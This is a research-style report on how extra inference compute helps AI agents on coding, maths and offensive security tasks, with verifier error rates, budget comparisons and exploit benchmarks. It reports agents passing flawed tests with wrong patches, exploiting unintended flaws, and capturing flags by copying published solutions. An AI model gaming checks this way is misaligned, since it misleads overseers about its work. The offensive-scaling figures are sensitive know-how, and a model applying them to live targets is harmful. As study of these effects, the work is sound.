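The table compares the two kinds of error for several verifiers. The rates for answers to mathematics problems come from the survey by Gupta and Joshi, and those for generated tests from Lu and colleagues. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Verifier | Task | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that compares the answer with a key | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
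| Language model that judges the answer | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol | Software issues | 11.4% | 49.8% |
| Tests written by DeepSeek V4-Pro | Software issues | 17.5% | 50.6% |

Gupta and Joshi found that programs that check answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, often because of formatting. Language-model judges and human-written code tests more often accept wrong answers.

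At the average rates in the table, an agent that submits the first patch to pass GPT-5.6 Sol's tests can succeed at most 33% of the time on an issue it solves in one attempt out of ten, and at most 81% of the time on one it solves in half its attempts. With tests by the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, the limits are 24% and 74%. These figures are rough because error rates vary between issues and the correctness labels come from official tests, which are sometimes wrong.

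A verifier's error rate on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They also cite a study in which an automated attacker looked for loopholes and found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. An agent that isn't looking for loopholes may still find some by accident if it makes enough attempts.

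### Better checks and ranking

Improving the verifier can raise the ceiling, which extra attempts cannot do. Reducing the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it from 69% to 92% on the issue the model solves in 10% of attempts, and from 17% to 50% on the issue it solves in 1%.

But stricter checks usually also reject more correct patches. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that filtered patches with generated tests. Of the patches that passed, 47.8% were correct, but the filter discarded 80% of all correct patches. Such a filter can still help an agent that makes many attempts, but an agent with one attempt has no other patch to use if the filter rejects a correct one. Using R2E-Gym's agent and judge, Iyengar found that rejecting patches with scores below 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%.

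Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared a single verdict with a majority vote of nine verdicts, each from a judge chosen at random from a group of eight. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from. On MATH-500, it made almost no difference. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a vote usually accepted them too.

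Some systems, such as CodeMonkeys and Kimi-Dev, rank all the attempts instead of submitting the first one that passes. Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling doesn't apply directly to them, because the highest-scoring attempt may be more reliable than an average accepted one. Iyengar proves that, as the number of attempts grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct attempts among those with the very highest scores. With R2E-Gym's agent and judge, choosing the highest-scoring of two or more attempts worked better than any fixed threshold Iyengar tried.

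The benefit of choosing answers by score depends on whether high scores indicate correct answers. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for judges that only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

### Verifiers that never accept a wrong answer

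If the false positive rate is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any task where the model has some chance of producing a correct solution and the verifier can recognise it. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of proof checkers such as Lean, which accept only valid proofs, so a wrong attempt uses computing time but never becomes the final answer. The flag in a capture-the-flag task has the same effect.

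Even a reliable checker can accept a wrong solution if it checks the wrong thing. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Similarly, a test suite can be completely reliable about the cases it covers and miss a fault elsewhere.

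### What remains unmeasured for agents

Researchers have measured false positives in agents' patches, but apparently not how the accuracy of the selected patch changes when one agent makes hundreds of attempts at an issue with realistic tests. Iyengar's longest experiment of this kind covered 16 attempts per issue. Iyengar estimates that extending it to 64 would take about 32,000 agent runs, and reports finding no public data with more than about 25 labelled attempts by one agent per issue.

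The data released by Brown and colleagues are an exception because they include 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite. Running generated tests on those patches would show whether accuracy levels off as the formula predicts, but only for a model from 2024. Newer agents would need their own measurements because their mistakes may be harder to detect with the same tests.

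## Many attempts, one longer attempt or a larger model

Extra computation can go toward making more attempts at a task, letting one attempt run longer, telling the agent how earlier attempts failed before it tries again, or running a larger model. The best choice depends mostly on why the agent fails.

### Bad luck or too little room

Suppose an agent may take 100 steps in total on each of two tasks. The first is to fix a bug that could be in any of several files. If the agent opens the right file early, it fixes the bug within 20 steps, but if it starts with the wrong file, it usually keeps following a false lead. The second task is to change a dozen files, which takes far more than 20 steps even when everything goes well.

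| Division of the 100 steps | Bug: each attempt succeeds | Bug: at least one succeeds | Large change: each attempt succeeds | Large change: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attempts of 20 | 20% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Two attempts of 50 | 24% | 42% | 5% | 10% |
| One attempt of 100 | 25% | 25% | 60% | 60% |

Five short attempts work best for the bug, because each fresh start gives the agent another chance to open the right file, but they are useless for the large change, since they all stop long before the work is finished.

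*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) gives the general formula. If F(c) is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within c steps, and the budget covers exactly q such attempts, then

P(success) = 1 − (1 − F(c))^q

The paper proves that no cutoff c is best for every task. An agent should restart only if a fresh attempt is more likely than the current one to succeed in the steps that remain. After 20 unsuccessful steps on the bug, the current attempt has about a 6% chance of succeeding in the other 80, while a fresh one has at least 24%.

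An agent will fail some tasks however it divides its steps among attempts, just as the Pythia models solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts. Those tasks need a better model. Information about earlier failures helps when it rules something out, for example by showing that the bug isn't in the file the agent edited last time.

It is hard to tell from a running attempt which kind of failure is under way. Failed attempts do tend to be longer. On SWE-bench Verified, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that they were 18.5% longer than successful ones with SWE-agent and 82.5% longer with OpenHands, another scaffold. But hard issues produce both long attempts and failures, so an attempt may be long because the issue is hard and not because the agent is lost. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites research in which the link between length and failure changed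 substantially once the researchers controlled for the task. A step limit based on averages over a whole benchmark could therefore cut off the hard tasks that need the most steps.

### One longer attempt

Longer attempts have brought modest gains for small open-weight models. In *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to fix bugs and varied how many rounds (exchanges between the model and its tools) each attempt could use. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 34.0% of SWE-bench Verified issues with a limit of 30 rounds and 36.6% with a limit of 75. Each additional 15 rounds brought a larger gain than the last (0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 points), although the paper describes diminishing returns.

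The 7-billion-parameter version went from 21.8% to 23.4%. However, the longer attempts required researchers to extend the amount of text it could read from 32,000 tokens to 160,000, and it had solved 22.8% before that change, so its net gain was only 0.6 points. *SWE-Master* (2026) tested a wider range and found significant gains between 25 and 150 turns, though the gains began to slow after about 125.

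Leading closed models can make use of far longer attempts, especially on security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of an attempt so the agent can continue when the full conversation no longer fits in the model's context window.

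In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so going from 10 to 20 million tokens added about as many percentage points as going from 1 to 2 million. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens. Models released since November 2025 gained more from the larger budgets than older models did.

An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. According to AISI, each success is expensive when the limit is very low, because almost every attempt fails. Raising the limit lowers the cost per success until most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already made a fatal mistake, and then the cost rises again. A user could look for the limit with the lowest cost per success on their own tasks. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure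 success rates precisely.

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, extends the work to other subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. The post doesn't specify whether this means 25 percentage points or a relative gain of 25%, which would be much smaller.

In the post, AISI also explains why some attempts run out of tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed rose with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions. The relationship is loose, but it implies that many tasks require a minimum number of tokens. If a task takes at least five million tokens, ten attempts with one million each will all fail. In one simulated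 network exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

### Dividing a fixed budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares one long attempt with several short ones that cost the same in total, which neither AISI post does. It makes the comparison on five benchmarks for six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All six are closed, so the results may not carry over to open-weight models. The comparison left out security tasks.

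The researchers ran each model up to ten times on every task with a large token limit. They then calculated the results they would have got by dividing the same total number of tokens among one, two, five or ten attempts. A model could keep working after submitting an answer, and an attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each submission was correct.

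| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
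| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Dividing the budget among several attempts helped a great deal on the two benchmarks where models only answer questions. On the other three, where they also run code, ten attempts did worse than one until the total budget was close to the maximum. On SWE-bench Pro, ten attempts beat one long attempt only when each of the ten had about 2.3 to 3 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is weak evidence because the test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 2.8 percentage points is about two more solutions across all six models.

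Once the token budget was large enough for ten adequate attempts, giving a single long attempt more tokens helped little. On SWE-bench Pro, raising the limit from 16 to 30 million tokens improved the score by only 0.3 points. Over 90% of unsuccessful attempts there ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and few ran out of tokens. Many of these failures therefore seem to resemble the bug in the earlier example, where more steps don't help an agent that has settled on a wrong explanation. On Terminal-Bench, over a third of unsuccessful attempts ran out of tokens.

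The comparison has several weaknesses. The scores measure coverage, so a user who made ten attempts would still have to find the correct one. The token budgets were equal, but a long attempt that stopped early left some of its tokens unused, which favors ten attempts. The researchers also derived the short attempts by cutting off long ones in their calculations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that an agent may plan differently if it knows its budget in advance. An agent that knew it had only three million tokens might work faster than one with 30 million.

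Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget across attempts. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with ten attempts than with one. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models get more out of a single long attempt. Newer models also fail less often, so extra attempts have fewer failures to correct.

Very long attempts may lose this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied tasks with no single right answer, only better and worse ones. It rated each agent's best result so far against other results on the same task, much as chess ratings compare players. The paper proves that keeping the best of many independent attempts raises this rating in proportion to the logarithm of the computation. After the first few compactions, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex improved no faster than that. The larger the total budget, the more separate sessions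 were worth running.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that the gains from longer attempts levelled off, while the benefit of parallel attempts depended on recognising the correct result. A user with a weak verifier may therefore prefer one long attempt, even when ten short ones are more likely to include a correct result.

### Learning from failed attempts

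An independent attempt can repeat an earlier attempt's mistake. *FC-SWE* (2026) trains a model to avoid this. When a patch fails verification, the system restores the original code and starts a new attempt that can see the failed patch and the verifier's feedback. With two attempts per issue on SWE-bench Verified, this method solved more issues than independent resampling. The trained model's solve rate was also 2.9 percentage points higher with one attempt, and 4.3 points higher with two, than that of a model given the same kind of training without these recovery attempts. It stayed ahead with up to eleven attempts, though it had trained with at most two.

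In the experiment by Gokul and colleagues, however, revising patches after test feedback helped much less than a perfect choice among four independent patches would have. A faulty test can also lead an agent to abandon a correct patch or, as Ahmed and colleagues found, to fit a wrong patch to the test.

Part of the gain from repeated submissions doesn't depend on telling the model whether they were correct. On SWE-bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model continue after its first submission raised the success rate by 16.0 points if it was told whether each submission was correct, and by 12.7 points if it wasn't. Almost all of the improvement came within four submissions. Asking a model to reconsider its answer may therefore be worthwhile even without a verifier, although these success rates count a task as solved if any submission was correct.

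Choosing what to carry over from a failed attempt is difficult because a full record takes up space and a summary may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the failure. Ding and Zhang avoid summaries by resuming an earlier attempt partway through, while Wei and colleagues, in their security study, refine the agent's prompt between attempts. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) found that a prompt change that improved a weak agent made a strong one solve fewer issues, so users probably need to retest such methods when they change models.

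### A larger model

When a verifier is perfect and attempts are independent, users can compare a small model with a larger one by cost-of-pass. METR describes this measure as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, which gives the average amount a user will spend to get a correct answer. Suppose a small model costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while a larger one costs $0.50 and succeeds 60% of the time. A success costs $1.00 on average with the small model and $0.83 with the larger one. On a harder task where their chances are 1% and 30%, the figures are $10.00 and $1.67.

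Hard tasks therefore tend to favor the larger model. A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers adds to this advantage, because the small model produces many more wrong answers for each correct one.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) makes a more general estimate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when it runs (inference) to reach the same score. An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson was 10 to 100 times as much. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI.

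The new estimate is based on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To reach a score of 70%, models from the group with less training computation needed 1.6 million tokens, while models with ten times as much needed 111,300. These published counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is slightly less than the estimate of 1.4. Both values fall within the earlier range.

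Ruiloba Portilla also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI used about nine times as much computation to train the larger model, which scored higher at every token budget. Extra tokens generally helped the larger model more on harder benchmarks, possibly because the smaller one had already solved the problems it could. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations.

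The pair also shows why a small model doesn't always allow many more attempts. For each token, gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. Since the computation per token depends mainly on the number of parameters in use, the larger model needs only about 40% more. Its main disadvantage for someone with their own hardware is the memory needed to hold more than five times as many parameters.

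These estimates come from one person's analysis of sparse public data. The training figures for most closed models are estimates, and computation per token varies between models. The analysis also covers only single runs with more or fewer tokens, and leaves repeated sampling and filtering to future research. Users therefore can't work out from the figure of 1.4 how many attempts by a small model would match one by a large model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also doesn't pay for its training, and can test both sizes on their own tasks.

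### Teams of agents

Several agents can also share one task instead of each attempting all of it. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, October 2026) tested teams in which a lead agent assigns work to others and combines the results. The main benchmark was ProgramBench, which has 200 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the new program from 0 to 1.

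The main experiments used three versions of GPT-5.6: the strong Sol, the cheaper Terra and the much cheaper Luna. Additional tests used Claude and Gemini models. The study included no open-weight models.

Teams of only Sol agents scored higher than Sol alone but cost three to seven times as much. The table shows teams whose lead kept working while its workers ran.

| Team | Score | Cost per task |
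|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 0.577 | $0.38 |
| Sol with Luna workers writing code | 0.563 | $0.45 |
| Sol with Luna workers checking code | 0.581 | $0.48 |
| Sol with Luna workers planning | 0.605 | $0.50 |
| Sol with Sol workers planning | 0.636 | $1.24 |
| Sol with Sol workers at every stage | 0.632 | $2.55 |

Cheap models were useful as planners, but when they wrote the code, the result was worse than when Sol worked alone. Luna planners achieved 47.5% of the improvement that Sol planners did, for 13.9% of the added cost. The planners ran the original program to learn how it behaves and reported back to Sol, which could use their findings without relying on their code. When Luna workers wrote the code, Sol had to assemble a program from weaker parts.

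Adding planners kept improving the score up to 16 planners, the most the researchers tried, while adding programmers or checkers stopped helping after four. The advantage of planning probably depends on the task, because agents on ProgramBench must discover what the program does. On a small benchmark that supplies the code's structure and tests, workers were usually most useful writing code. Fixing a bug from a clear report may be more like the small benchmark.

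A strong lead also mattered more than strong workers. Terra with Luna planners scored 0.516, well below Sol alone. Teams of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than a single Haiku agent and cost roughly twice as much. A small open-weight model running on a home computer might have the same difficulty coordinating copies of itself. A large open-weight lead with small planners seems more promising, but this experiment did not include one.

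Samway and colleagues did not compare teams with repeated attempts by a single agent, but their data allow a rough comparison. Two solo runs by Sol on the same task differed by 0.066 points on average. The better of two results exceeds their average by half the difference, so two runs with a perfect selector would score about 0.610 and cost $0.76 per task. Sol with Luna planners scored slightly lower, but cost $0.50 and needed no selector. A full Sol team cost $2.55, enough for six solo attempts, but whether those would beat the team depends on how well the user could choose among them.

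## Exploitation tasks, where success confirms itself

A user who makes six attempts at writing a program still has to find the best one, but in some security tasks a captured flag or a crashed program confirms success. Wei and colleagues argue that this makes security work unusually well suited to repeated attempts. The money at stake also makes criminals and researchers seeking bug bounties willing to pay for the computing.

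When success is clear, the agent can also stop as soon as it succeeds. With a 20% chance of success on each attempt and a limit of ten, it makes about 4.5 attempts on average. A system that ranks ten patches has to generate all ten and then run tests or a judge to choose one. At the same success rate, both have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct result, but the ranking system might submit an incorrect patch even when it has a correct one.

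### Resettable and live targets

Repeated sampling also needs a task that can be reset, such as one that runs against a copy of a program on the user's own computer. A live network changes with each failure. It may lock an account or block the address the attempts come from, and an administrator who reads the logs may find the flaw and fix it.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of success on each attempt. With 50 attempts at a resettable task, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If a live system shuts it out after three failures, its chance is 14%. If each failure instead has a 10% chance of ending the agent's access, its chance of ever succeeding is

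0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 34%

Patience can't raise this limit, but a better model can. Doubling the chance per attempt to 10% raises it to 53%.

Wei and colleagues note that someone facing a live target can prepare on a copy and then make a single real attempt. The copy helps only as far as it resembles the original, and an outsider may not know how the owners have configured the original or how they monitor it.

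### Eight GPU-hours on contest puzzles

In May 2025, Wei and colleagues measured how much a small computing budget could improve an open-weight agent. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct in a scaffold built for capture-the-flag contests, with 12 attempts per task and at most 20 rounds per attempt. The tasks came from InterCode CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench. The researchers dropped ten InterCode tasks that nobody could solve any more, mostly because the contest's servers had gone offline. They used 54 of the other InterCode tasks for development and 36 for testing.

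A single attempt solved 58% of the 36 test tasks on average. With eight hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 card, the best method improved this by more than 40% in relative terms. A 40% gain would raise the success rate by about 23 percentage points to about 81%, or eight more tasks solved. Renting the card for those eight hours would cost less than $36, or about $1 per task.

Repeating the same attempt is enough to get most of that gain. The table compares retrying alone with a method in which the model revises its instructions after each failure.

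| Attempts per task | Tasks still unsolved, plain repetition | Tasks still unsolved, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Revising the instructions was better from the second attempt onward, and Wei and colleagues rank it first among their methods for a fixed budget. But its lead was always less than one task out of 36.

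They also trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at the development tasks. The version with the most training did better on its first attempt at those tasks, but its solutions became less varied, which lowered its success rate when it had many attempts. On the test tasks, it got stuck repeating the same output about twice as often as it had before training. An average of 16.2 test tasks remained unsolved before training, 16.8 after light training and 16.6 after more. These counts don't show an improvement, although Wei and colleagues say light training helped on the test tasks too.

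The same experiments suggest how much the ability to reset helps. A user who gets only one attempt per task has to improve the agent in advance. Having the model redesign its own scaffold reduced the number of unsolved test tasks from 16.2 to 13.2, while allowing ten attempts without any preparation reduced it by eight.

InterCode's high-school puzzles are fairly easy. On the harder collections, one attempt per task solved, on average, fewer than 3 of Cybench's 40 tasks and fewer than 7 of NYU CTF's 200. Extra attempts raised these scores too.

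### Flags captured through the wrong flaw

More recent tests use flaws in real software. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks based on known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. It must turn that input into a working exploit, which gives it access it should not have, and use that access to read a flag. It can reset the target at any time.

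A captured flag proves that the agent gained access, but not that it used the flaw it was given. Each model made one two-hour attempt per task.

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 11 | 4 |

In most of the other cases the researchers examined, the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. Whether these flags are false positives depends on the user's goal. An intruder who wants access has no reason to care which flaw provides it, but a maintainer who needs to know whether one particular bug is dangerous would learn nothing about it from 43% of GPT-5.5's flags.

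ExploitGym therefore counts an attempt as a success only if an AI judge also finds that it used the intended flaw. Of two judges tested on 58 attempts, one agreed with human experts on all 58 and the other on 56. Judges of software patches are much less reliable, probably because their task is harder. In ExploitGym, the exploit already works, and the judge only has to identify the flaw it used.

An agent can also obtain a flag without solving the task. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that captured 19 of the 27 flags in a commercial training network. It had found published solutions online, and the researchers accepted only 14 of the flags as its own work. All 19 flags were genuine, so a program that checked only their values would have accepted them.

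The ExploitGym scores also come from software with its standard protections turned off. When the researchers turned them on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. But the scores probably understate what the models can do, because they count only one attempt per task. Together, the models succeeded on 239 tasks when all attempts are counted, including some six-hour ones.

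### Parallel open-weight agents

*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 than with their predecessor, GLM-5.1, whose four successes had suggested that open-weight models were far behind. The paper's scaffold runs several agents at once on different approaches to the same task. The agents share what they learn, and the scaffold accepts a step as progress only if running the software confirms it. It also gives the agents security knowledge written for each stage.

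On Cybench, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of 40 tasks with this scaffold and 35 with OpenCode, an ordinary coding scaffold. The paper counts each eight-hour session as a single attempt, although up to three agents work in parallel. Its pass@1 therefore includes some of the benefit of trying several approaches.

The researchers could not afford to run all of ExploitGym, so their security experts selected a subset for each model. The table compares the results on these subsets with published GPT-5.5 results on the whole benchmark, which had 869 tasks in this comparison. A task counts as solved if the agent used the intended flaw.

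| System | Tasks tried | Solved | Average cost per task | Reported successes per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with DoGNAVY-Exploit | 225 | 79 | $4.80 | 18.94 |
| GLM-5.3 with DoGNAVY-Exploit | 485 | 157 | $20.91 | 8.64 |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI | 869 | 129 | $35.43 | 4.19 |

The last column comes from this formula:

successes per $1,000 = (1,000 ÷ average cost per task) × (tasks solved ÷ 869)

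The formula treats every task the GLM agents did not try as a failure, which Wang, Guo and colleagues call conservative. But it also assumes those tasks would have cost as much as the selected ones, and they might have cost more. Dividing the successes by the actual spending on the selected tasks gives about 73 successes per $1,000 for GLM-5.2 and 15 for GLM-5.3. Those figures are not comparable with GPT-5.5's either, because the experts may have chosen easier tasks. A fair test would run GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, preferably with the same scaffold. GPT-5.5 used a general coding scaffold without the added security knowledge and had a six-hour limit.

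The costs are also based on the prices that model providers charge. Someone running the models on their own hardware would have different costs.

A smaller experiment on 40 tasks tested the effect of working in parallel. GLM-5.3 solved 30 tasks with the complete scaffold and 18 when it could explore only one approach at a time. This restriction also raised the average cost from $8.61 to $13.95, because unsuccessful searches went on for longer. Without the security knowledge, the model solved 24 tasks, so human expertise accounts for part of the system's success. Turning off the shared memory had the smallest effect, reducing the number solved to 28.

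The models often exploited the wrong flaw here too. GLM-5.2 did so for 31 of its 110 flags, and GLM-5.3 for 40 of its 197. All but one of these 71 cases involved ordinary programs, which can be exploited in more ways than V8 or the kernel.

### Small models on one graphics card

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to what an individual could do at home. It tested 12 configurations of Qwen models on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a card with 96 GB of memory. Each agent received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to trigger the flaw with an input that crashed the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. This goal is more limited than ExploitGym's, since a crash doesn't give anyone access to anything.

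Each configuration had three attempts at each of ten tasks from CyberGym, a large collection of real software flaws, with a limit of two hours per attempt. Of the 360 attempts, 211 succeeded. On the six easier tasks the success rate was 85%, and even the smallest model, with four billion parameters, solved most of them. On the four hard tasks, 27 of 144 attempts succeeded, or 19%.

The table shows some of the configurations. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so the model takes up less memory. The 35B-A3B model has 35 billion parameters but uses only three billion for each token.

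| Model | Size of weights | Solved, all tasks (of 30) | Solved, hard tasks (of 12) | Median time, hard tasks | Tokens per success, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8 GB | 14 | 0 | 8 min | – |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 54 GB | 18 | 1 | 46 min | 67 million |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 54 GB | 21 | 4 | 75 min | 32 million |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 70 GB | 21 | 4 | 10 min | 67 million |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 54 GB | 21 | 4 | 120 min | 25 million |
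| Qwen3.8 27B, quantized to 8 bits | 27 GB | 21 | 8 | 73 min | 14 million |

The quantized Qwen3.8 did better on the hard tasks partly because it was faster. The full version ran out of time in 7 of its 12 attempts. With only 12 attempts per configuration, differences of one or two successes mean little.

In each attempt, an agent could submit any number of candidate inputs and see whether each one worked. The first candidate worked in 48.5% of the attempts that included a submission. When the first candidate failed, the second worked 14.8% of the time, and each later one about 3% of the time. The success rate fell partly because the attempts that reached a tenth candidate were mostly on hard tasks, but the agents also repeated their mistakes. In one attempt, an agent submitted 243 candidates with the same formatting error, and the program rejected them all before reaching the flawed code.

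Almost every attempt the researchers examined had identified the right flaw early, including the failed ones. The agents lacked useful feedback, because a badly formed file and a nearly correct one gave the same result. A check that reliably confirms success may therefore do little to help an agent recover from failure.

A fresh start gives the model another chance to avoid such an error. The model that submitted 243 bad candidates in one attempt solved the same task in another with its eighth candidate. The quantized Qwen3.8 succeeded in 8 of its 12 attempts at the four hard tasks and solved each task at least once. Its coverage therefore rose from 67% with one attempt to 100% with three, although four tasks are too few for a reliable estimate.

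Failed attempts used 94% of the tokens on the hard tasks. None of the 23 attempts that reached the time limit succeeded, and another 17 ended because a command never finished. The 360 attempts took about 100 hours of computing, or 17 minutes each on average.

Two of the easier tasks were almost impossible to fail, because even an empty file triggers the crash. Without them, the overall success rate falls from 59% to 50%. The check also needs the repaired version of the program to show whether an input triggers the intended flaw or a different one. If nobody has repaired the flaw, that version doesn't exist, and a crash alone doesn't show which flaw caused it.

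Defenders can use inputs like these to check whether a repair works. Nong and Cai (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models*, combined conventional program analysis with open-weight models that they had trained for the purpose and ran locally. They tested the system on 250 published flaws for which no triggering input was public. It produced a working input for 74.8% of them when it could use the official repair as a guide, and for 65.1% when it could not. The inputs also exposed six faulty repairs, which the developers have since corrected.

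### Networks with defenders

Contest puzzles and copied programs can be reset, and nobody is defending them. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to move from one machine to the next. These are more like live targets, but they have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

The price of an attempt would hardly discourage anyone from trying again. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token attempt on one of these ranges cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But on a real network, alarms from the first attempt might prevent a second.

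Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models broke into a range called Zero Energy, which has stronger protections than AISI's earlier ranges. It also has no planted route for the agent to find, so it avoids a common objection to cyber ranges. But it still had no active defenders, and both models are closed.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, most of whom work for security companies, tested how defenders affect an AI agent's attack. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks for an hour each, first with no defenders and then with AI agents defending them. The table shows how many flags it captured.

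| Defense | Network of 6 machines (6 flags) | Network of 30 machines (30 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One agent, protecting one machine | 4 | 18–21 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 | 0 |

A single agent that controlled the whole network cost between $1.31 and $6.41 per session. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on an organization's own hardware. Both models stopped the attacker completely when they covered every machine.

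The defending agents were less successful on a more realistic company network, even though they knew its layout and had a 30-minute head start. The attacker took over 45% fewer machines when Opus 4.6 was defending, but with alias2-mini it took over 11 of 13, as many as with no defense.

The zeros in the table also overstate how well the defense would work in practice. On the larger network, the defending agents blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This kept the attacker out but would also have shut out employees and customers who needed those servers.

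## Searching for vulnerabilities, where reports must be checked

When an agent reports a vulnerability from reading source code, someone has to check it, because the agent hasn't demonstrated the flaw as it would by capturing a flag or crashing a program. The flaw may not exist, a safeguard elsewhere may make it harmless, or an outsider may have no way to reach the code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) finds high rates of false reports for both language models and traditional code scanners.

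Repeating such a search produces more real findings and more false ones but, as with an imperfect verifier, doesn't improve the ratio between them. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on Linux kernel code that contained a known flaw. The model found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and made a false report in 28 (the published counts add up to 102). Another 100 runs would probably produce about 8 more correct reports, all of the same flaw, and 28 more false ones.

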